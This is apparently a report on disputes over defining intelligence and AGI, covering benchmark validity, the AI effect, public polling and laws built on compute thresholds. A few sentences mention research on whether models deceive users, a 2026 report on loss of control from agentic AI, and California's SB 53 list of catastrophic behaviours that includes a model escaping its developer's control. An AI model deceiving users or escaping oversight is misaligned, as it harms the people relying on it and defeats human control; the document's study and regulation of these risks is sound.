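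People nevertheless drew broad conclusions. When Microsoft's DeBERTa beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". DeBERTa could classify and match sentences but couldn't hold a conversation.

A finite test could support a general claim if its designers specified the range of tasks it covered and sampled from that range fairly. An opinion poll can likewise describe a whole country by asking a thousand people, because the pollster knows what population the sample represents. Raji and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded that no dataset could measure general ability, even if it were expanded. GLUE couldn't support such a claim because its tasks came from colleagues' suggestions, not a fair sample of a defined range. Bean and colleagues found a similar problem in some later benchmarks, with 12.3%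 of those they reviewed relying entirely on data that was easy to get.

Averaging scores across tasks adds another problem, which Raji and colleagues illustrate with an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough to tell species of iris apart, but not to tell which mushrooms are safe to eat. A model's average score over both tasks is little help in deciding whether to trust it with either.

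### Matching the claim to the evidence

Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks to go back to specific, practical tasks. Later reformers have looked for ways to make broader claims safely. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim instead of the test, and ask what evidence it needs. They use the example of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same high score could lead someone to make any of these claims:

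| Claim about the model | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | The questions cover the subjects fairly, and the result holds for similar questions elsewhere |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | Also, GPQA scores predict results on other kinds of science question, such as those in real graduate exams |
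| It can reason in general | Also, the score reflects reasoning rather than knowledge or memory, and agrees with other tests of reasoning |

Salaudeen and colleagues think GPQA reasonably supports the narrowest claim. They found no evidence that its scores predicted later results on other specialised exams, and they couldn't tell whether it measured scientific reasoning or knowledge. Findings by Desai and colleagues a year later suggest this doubt was justified.

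On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid without saying what for. A test can be useful when nobody agrees on what it measures. If scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad reliably predicted results in a university algebra course, the university could use them, whether they reflected mathematical reasoning or skill at spotting patterns. This is close to the position of people who would measure first and define later, but the approach only works for predictions that someone can check.

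Claims about a construct need much more evidence. Psychologists have a rough account of how constructs such as working memory and reasoning relate to one another and to particular tests. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no such account, so they can't say what else should be true of a model that reasons well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied their framework to tests of dangerous behaviour and had to leave out one of its main checks, comparison with an established standard, because none exists.

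Wallach and colleagues put more weight on the definition. They distinguish between the broad idea behind a word, the explicit definition a researcher adopts, and the test with its scores. In their experience, AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the test. For instance, the makers of two popular stereotyping benchmarks gave crowdworkers a loose definition to apply. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they could easily disagree.

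Writing the definition down separately lets readers tell whether a critic is disputing the concept, for example by saying that true generalisations shouldn't count, or the test, for example by saying that the crowdworkers misread their instructions. People who can't read code can also join an argument about the concept. Wallach and colleagues took the scheme from political science. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), political scientists had faced much the same criticism of their measurements two decades earlier.

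These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that following them leads to better systems, and Wallach and colleagues don't promise that it will.

### When the construct is disputed

A benchmark author who wants to test reasoning can't wait for philosophers and psychologists to agree on what it is. The recommendations of Bean, Salaudeen, Wallach and their colleagues suggest a practical way to proceed:

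1. State the definition and what it leaves out. The author of the baker problems might define reasoning as solving arithmetic problems of two to eight steps, and say that the test doesn't cover geometry or proof.
2. Say what doesn't count. Bean and colleagues suggest this for concepts that are hard to define, and their example is that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. People who disagree about what reasoning is may still agree on that.
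3. Score separate abilities separately. If the problems require reading and arithmetic, test those on their own as well.
4. Look for other explanations of the score. This means keeping some questions secret, rewording others, and checking by hand a sample of the answers that the software marked wrong.
5. Make the conclusion no broader than the evidence.

It also helps to publish every answer with its working, so that people who reject the definition can apply their own. Skim scores 85% if only correct answers count, but very little if reasoning requires a valid method. If a set of models ranks in the same order under both definitions, the dispute doesn't affect the comparison, and if the order changes, readers know that the definition is responsible.

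All this takes time and money. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their study. But they have published the models' answers, so anyone who builds a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it resembles.

### What stalled research would look like

The complaint that disagreement about definitions holds back research is hard to assess without testable predictions. If it were true, researchers would have no shared milestones, be unable to compare their results, and keep repeating work others had already done.

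Wang saw signs of the first problem. Most sciences have rival schools that agree on which problems to study, he wrote, but AI researchers didn't agree even on that. The field had split into areas such as planning, vision and language, each with its own theories. Wang quotes two presidents of the main American AI society. In 1998 Randall Davis welcomed the many ways of thinking about intelligence, while in 2006 Ronald Brachman worried that the community was fragmenting.

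Wang doubted that researchers could easily combine these areas. Wang also warned that design decisions within a single project could serve different ideas of AI, giving the project conflicting aims that no technical fix would resolve.

Language models have since weakened this argument. A single model can now plan, write programs, describe pictures and translate. Its developers trained one large system on a great deal of data, rather than joining the old fragments together as Brachman had hoped, and it acquired many of the abilities that separate groups had studied. Wang could reply that this is progress only for people who define intelligence by the problems a system can solve, since by his own definition a model that stops learning when its training ends still lacks something essential.

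Researchers share milestones for particular tasks. Competing companies report scores on many of the same benchmarks, and Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks for their bet. But researchers have no agreed milestone for AGI, which Burnell and colleagues consider a real problem because it makes it hard to tell how far away AGI is. Krakauer notes that within months, AI systems reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks, which then need replacing, whereas tests for people last for decades. This happens because the systems improve so quickly, so it is little evidence that research has stalled.

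There is better evidence that AI researchers have repeated earlier work. Krakauer observes that they have debated general intelligence "largely without reference to" the research on testing people, which he calls surprising but says he doesn't mean as a criticism. The omission still led to duplicated effort, because psychologists had already worked out the idea of construct validity in the 1950s, including the method that Desai and colleagues adapted in 2026.

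The reformers have repeated one another too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations for evaluating AI from 52 separate studies and merged them into one framework. Even these studies differed on what "evaluation" covered, with some using it to mean measuring performance on a task and others using it to mean assessing risks to society.

Psychologists, like AI researchers, have never agreed on what intelligence is, but their methods work anyway. AI researchers could have borrowed those methods at any time, so the lack of a definition doesn't explain why they neglected psychology.

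### Shared tests without a shared definition

The history of benchmarks shows that researchers can compare results without agreeing on what intelligence is. Raji and colleagues, though critical of benchmarks, describe how researchers on speech recognition and translation adopted the Common Task Framework in the 1980s. Everyone got the same training data and worked on the same task, and a referee scored the results. Researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. They had to agree on which words a speaker had said, but they didn't need a theory of what understanding speech is.

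Face recognition is an even clearer case. Before 1993, few research groups tested their programs on the same photographs, so nobody could tell which program was best. The complaint about definitions predicts this problem, but a shared test, rather than a definition, solved it. The US government spent more than $6.5 million on a common set of photographs and a competition.

Later benchmarks had a similar effect. Raji and colleagues accept that the current wave of neural networks depended on ImageNet, despite its odd categories. Salaudeen and colleagues add that techniques that improve results on several benchmarks also tend to work on new, practical tasks. A flawed test can therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even when it poorly measures the ability it is named after.

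Agreeing on a definition of intelligence also has risks. In the 1960s, chess became a favourite problem in AI, and researchers concentrated on searching through long sequences of moves because that won games. Other problems and approaches got less attention. If the whole field had adopted a definition then, it might well have chosen one that suited chess programs, and people who wanted to train neural networks might have found it harder to get funding.

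Biology has also advanced without an agreed definition of a central term. Biologists discovered how species evolve while still disagreeing about what a species is. Darwin remarked in 1859 that no definition of "species" had satisfied every naturalist, and none has since. Many biologists define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, but this definition doesn't fit bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and it can't be tested on extinct animals known only from fossils. Others define a species as a separate branch of the evolutionary tree, which can give a different number of species.

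The word "gene" has a similar history. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 without saying what a gene was made of. Within a few years geneticists were mapping the positions of genes on the chromosomes of fruit flies, four decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Biologists still draw the boundaries of a gene in different ways, because one stretch of DNA can contribute to several products. But the early geneticists agreed on how to cross flies and count the offspring with each trait, so, like the speech researchers, they could check one another's results without settling what the word meant.

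### Building systems and understanding them

Scores on ARC's games and the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within a year, so it is very unlikely that research on building AI has stalled. Even allowing for better harnesses, the systems can do much more than they could in 2024, though their developers still disagree about what AGI is.

This shows that researchers can make progress before they have a definition. The disagreement may still have slowed the field, but nobody knows how fast it would have moved otherwise.

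Researchers have made less progress in understanding AI systems. Researchers who understand a system can say which abilities its results depend on and predict how it will do at something new. They still can't reliably tell a test of reasoning from a test of knowledge. ARC's designers wrongly predicted how efficiently AI would play their games, and researchers could explain GPT-5.5's very different results on two sets of professional tasks only after seeing the scores.

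Some research on understanding goes ahead without a definition of intelligence. For example, someone can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding whether it is intelligent. Aguilera Briones thinks the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is a serious problem for governance, but accepts that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose doesn't need the label. The researchers who want the field to drop AGI as its goal would presumably welcome more work of this kind.

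Judging by the three invented models, a definition would help only partly with the rest. Parrot's score is misleading because the model had already seen the questions, and to establish that, a tester needs secret questions or a look at the training data. For Wordy, the tester needs better marking software. Agreeing on what reasoning is would not help in either case. It would help with Skim, because people who define reasoning by its results disagree with people who define it by its method about whether a shortcut that usually works counts as reasoning. An agreed definition would settle that, but a tester would still have to add the 3 ovens to the problem to find out that Skim was using a shortcut.

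## How the disagreement affects public debate, contracts and law

The disagreement may have harmed public debate more than it has harmed research, because researchers can look up which definition a colleague used, while most other people hear only that a machine is or isn't intelligent. Some people complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, and others complain that companies lower it until they can announce success.

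### The AI effect

McCorduck complained that critics answered each new program with "that's not thinking". People tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is now called the AI effect. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized a short version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said he had been talking about intelligence, not AI.

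The two versions describe different things. Reading printed text by machine was once a research problem in AI, but when it became reliable, people called it scanning. They changed what they called AI without having to change their minds about intelligence. Tesler's own version describes people changing their minds about intelligence, or at least their standards for it.

Chess is the usual example. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted that a program that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people narrowed their idea of thinking. Attention moved to Go, which has far too many possible positions for a program to win by Deep Blue's methods. In July 1997 a *New York Times* article suggested that beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming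 as good as real intelligence. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and people soon described it as another narrow system.

*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025, reports Hofstadter's explanation that people downgrade whatever machines learn to do so that humans stay special. A friend of the article's author says that if people in 1995 could have tried today's AI, most would have called its intelligence humanlike or better.

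He is probably right about their first impression. But first impressions of chatbots are often generous, and some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook even ELIZA for a human. After a few months of use, people in 1995 might have noticed the same gaps that people complain about now.

### When a changed standard is a lesson

Hofstadter himself changed his standard. In the same 1979 book, he predicted that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, although it could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter concluded that chess needed less thought than he had supposed. He was right to change his mind, because he had made a definite prediction and it was wrong.

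*Summits and Goalposts* calls such cases false summits. A climber who reaches what looked like the top of a mountain and sees higher ground behind it hasn't moved the summit. The essay argues that abilities that once seemed sufficient for reasoning or creativity may likewise stop seeming sufficient once a language model has them, and that the usual charge of moving the goalposts is "too quick".

But someone who never intends to admit that a machine is intelligent can also claim that a test it passed didn't measure intelligence after all. One way to tell this person from a sincere critic is to check whether the critic stated the objection before the machine passed. Block published his objection to the Turing test in 1981, more than forty years before GPT-4.5 passed a version of it, so people who repeat it now aren't inventing an excuse.

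The timing of an objection isn't enough to judge it by, though. Hofstadter changed his view only after seeing how chess programs won, because he could hardly have known earlier. Someone who has said since 1960 that no machine will ever think, whatever it does, has been consistent without learning anything. A late objection is still good if it makes a prediction that could turn out false.

In 2016, for example, someone who said that a Go program didn't understand the game as people do might have seemed to be making excuses, but later research gave the doubt some substance. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. This showed that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger a human champion would have seen. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique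 and won 14 of 15 games.

A critic might say that only an intelligent machine could write a good sonnet, then, when a machine writes one, reply that poetry is just patterns of words. This reply is evasion if the critic can't name anything the machine will fail to do, or give any reason that wouldn't count equally against human poets.

Scientific American's own article comes close to this. It criticizes shifting goalposts, then says that "there's something missing" and mentions how complex it is to be an embodied human. Turing deliberately left bodies out of his test. A body may still matter, but the article doesn't say what a machine without one will be unable to do.

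### Declaring the goal met

According to Musser, the AI field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading companies are now trying to remove it. Brockman's and Huang's announcements about Astra in September 2026 are the clearest examples.

A company that wants to announce that it has achieved AGI can choose from many definitions. In the week after Astra's release, the Italian newspaper article *Tutti aspettano l'AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos'è* (il Giornale, 2026) compared the criteria of eight well-known people in AI. Marcus wants a machine to be about as reliable as a person. By AGI, Elon Musk tends to mean a machine smarter overall than any individual human. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", for systems smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. The researcher Yann LeCun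 objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence isn't general either.

The rule for critics also applies to companies. An announcement means something if the company said in advance what would count and then showed that its system had met that standard. OpenAI had a definition in its charter, but Brockman didn't show that Astra met it.

Loosely worded announcements can also mislead people about what the company is claiming. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or a machine that is conscious or has a soul. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean a conscious machine may think OpenAI has announced one.

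### What the public has in mind

There is little recent evidence about what the public means by "intelligent" or "AGI". Most polls ask about AI in general, and people have different things in mind when they answer. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 29% named chatbots, the most common answer. Robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, were named by 8%, and search engines by 3%. About half didn't use chatbots.

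Many people don't know the technical terms. In an April 2026 YouGov survey, only 34% of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". The blog post *My hobby* describes asking 38 people what "AGI" stands for. Only 63% knew, and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". This survey was informal, so it isn't reliable evidence about the public as a whole.

A 2023 survey suggests that people don't use "AGI" as researchers do. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports when American adults expected several kinds of AI to arrive. The survey did not define these terms. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. *Public opinion on AI safety* puts the main 2023 sample at 1,169 people and a supplementary one at 1,099, so the gap is unlikely to be due only to chance. Many researchers use "AGI" and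 "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, but these respondents seem to have thought of AGI as something weaker. Three years of news about AI may have changed how people understand the term.

The best recent evidence on whether people think AI is intelligent comes from YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a poll of 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026. It asked whether AI was better or worse than people at thinking and at answering several kinds of question:

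| | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, compared with the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

The public is therefore divided, much as the experts are, and people's answers depend on which ability the question names. The poll's margin of error is about four points, so it can't show which side is ahead on thinking in general.

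Some answers probably reflected people's opinions of whoever AI was being compared with, rather than of AI. People rated AI above the average person by 4 points, but above Democrats by 13 and above Republicans by 15. Most Americans lean towards one of the two parties, so these figures are hard to reconcile as estimates of ability. YouGov attributes the pattern to each party's supporters having a low opinion of the other party's intelligence. Likewise, the 52% who said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump may have been expressing mainly their opinion of Trump.

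People's opinions of AI may depend as much on which effects they consider as on which product they have in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes a survey of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. Half agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

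Second Raven, a polling newsletter, concludes that what people were thinking about determined their answers. The survey can't establish that, because nobody assigned people to think about one thing or the other. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention lost jobs when the interviewer asked for reasons.

Pollsters can avoid some of this confusion by describing the system they mean. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey listed the abilities of "Expert-level AI" rather than relying on the term "AGI". These abilities included doing original research without guidance, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist, and learning entirely new skills. 56% of respondents thought that such AI should either never be developed or be developed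 only once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

That figure is easier to interpret than an opinion about "AGI". But the description combined seven abilities, so someone who would welcome the medical part and fear the rest could not say so. It also included critics' warnings of significant risks, which may have influenced people's answers.

### An experiment on wording

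Critics often worry that words such as "intelligent", "thinks" and "understands" make people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the general idea on 815 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

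The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. The version that described AI in human terms said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". Some people read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe.

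The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI and whether they thought AI would become as good as doctors. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Two earlier experiments they cite, from 2024 and 2025, also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related language on judgements of AI products.

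The warnings did lower people's opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For safety testing, the results were about 37 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. For the effect on society, the factor was over 147,000. The safety testing result is also less trustworthy because the questions were different before and after the reading, so part of the change may have come from the new questions.

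This is good evidence that a few human-like phrases don't quickly change what people think of AI. It doesn't rule out a slow effect from years of reading that machines think. Hou and colleagues also didn't test the most relevant term by comparing a system called "AGI" with the same system under a plainer name. An announcement that AGI has arrived also makes a factual claim, and judging by the warnings, people may well react to factual claims.

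### Who gains from a vague term

Some critics think the confusion is useful to the industry. Hanna and Bender argue that talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words seem able to do science or repair public services, and that it encourages people to put off dealing with present problems in the hope that a future machine will solve them. They quote Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who was not worried about AI's emissions because he thought AGI would solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI affect policy, and give as examples Stargate, a huge investment programme for AI infrastructure, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

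Critics are right to be suspicious of a promise that nobody can check, but some of their examples aren't vague. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that AI could end all disease within five to ten years. That may be wildly optimistic, but anyone will be able to see whether it has happened. In other examples, the speaker was talking about "AI", not AGI. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, so whatever influence the promise of AGI had was limited.

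A loose term can also be useful to people with nothing to sell. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". The term "AGI" gave the few researchers who wanted to build them a shared name for their work, long before there was much money in it. People who fear advanced AI also use the term. A government can start to think about very capable AI before anyone has defined it, just as a town can prepare for "a big storm" before anyone knows its wind speed.

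The defence of using "AGI" loosely gets weaker as AI systems become more capable. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes a writer who says the term used to be helpful as a loose reference to far more capable systems that people might one day build. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so it is no longer clear what the term refers to. Officials who have to decide when to act need a measurable threshold.

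### Laws that leave intelligence undefined

If public debate couldn't advance without a definition of intelligence, legislators should have been unable to write laws about AI. An undated article in The Conversation predicted that they would need a definition, saying that laws and policies "simply will not operate without one". It suggested starting from Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because regulators could specify the environments and measure a system's ability in them. But it also noted that regulators would need to test separate abilities, and that a definition of general intelligence might not divide into them.

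Legislators have since passed such laws by defining something easier to define than intelligence. Similarly, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI clause in their contract with dates.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system roughly by how it works, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system can have varying levels of autonomy and "may" adapt after release. Because of the word "may", the definition covers models whether or not they learn after release, which avoids one of the main disputes about intelligence. People who side with Minsky and people who side with Schank can therefore apply the same law. Most of the Act's duties depend on what people use the system for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, faces much stricter rules than a spam filter.

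The first draft of the definition, in 2021, relied on a list of programming techniques, which legislators replaced before they passed the Act. The final definition doesn't match ordinary usage. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that place some simple programs outside it, including a chess program that searches through moves and scores the positions with fixed rules. Deep Blue, a famous example of AI since 1997, worked in broadly that way, so it might not count as AI under European law.

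For the most powerful models, legislators have mostly relied on computing power, measured in arithmetic operations such as multiplications.

| Rule | Training computation | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| US executive order (2023, revoked in January 2025) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report their safety tests to the government |
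| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Developers have to publish safety information, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million |

A developer can estimate the figure with simple arithmetic. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Turing test study, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So the total is about

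6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Lawyers can establish this without having an opinion on whether the model is intelligent, and a developer can work it out before training begins.

Legislators have also listed specific dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A machine could do any of these without meeting Chollet's, Wang's or Hendrycks's definition.

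So the disagreement about intelligence hasn't prevented legislation. These laws use working definitions to determine which companies have which duties, and legislators can change the definitions when they work badly.

### What the substitutes miss

Simple software can do great harm. Australia's "robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely because it divided their yearly income evenly across fortnights instead of using what they had earned in each one. The AI Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a scheme like this would probably fall outside it, though other laws may apply.

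Training computation is also an imperfect guide to ability. As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computation, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A specialised model may be dangerous at a modest size, which is why the American order had a much lower threshold for biology. Developers can also improve a system without more training. GPT-6 Astra did much better at ARC's games with a harness that let it keep its reasoning, although the harness did not change the amount of computation used to train the model.

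The EU's legislators expected some of these problems. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. The Commission can consider benchmark results when deciding whether to apply those duties, so officials face the same doubts as researchers about what a score measures.

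A list of dangers leaves out whatever its drafters didn't think of. California's list requires many deaths or injuries, or very large losses, from a single incident, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that harmed a thousand people in separate conversations. The listed dangers also need tests. To find out whether a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, someone has to choose the experts and the tasks. Testers can't safely let volunteers finish making the weapon, so they also have to judge how much success at a harmless substitute task shows about the real one.
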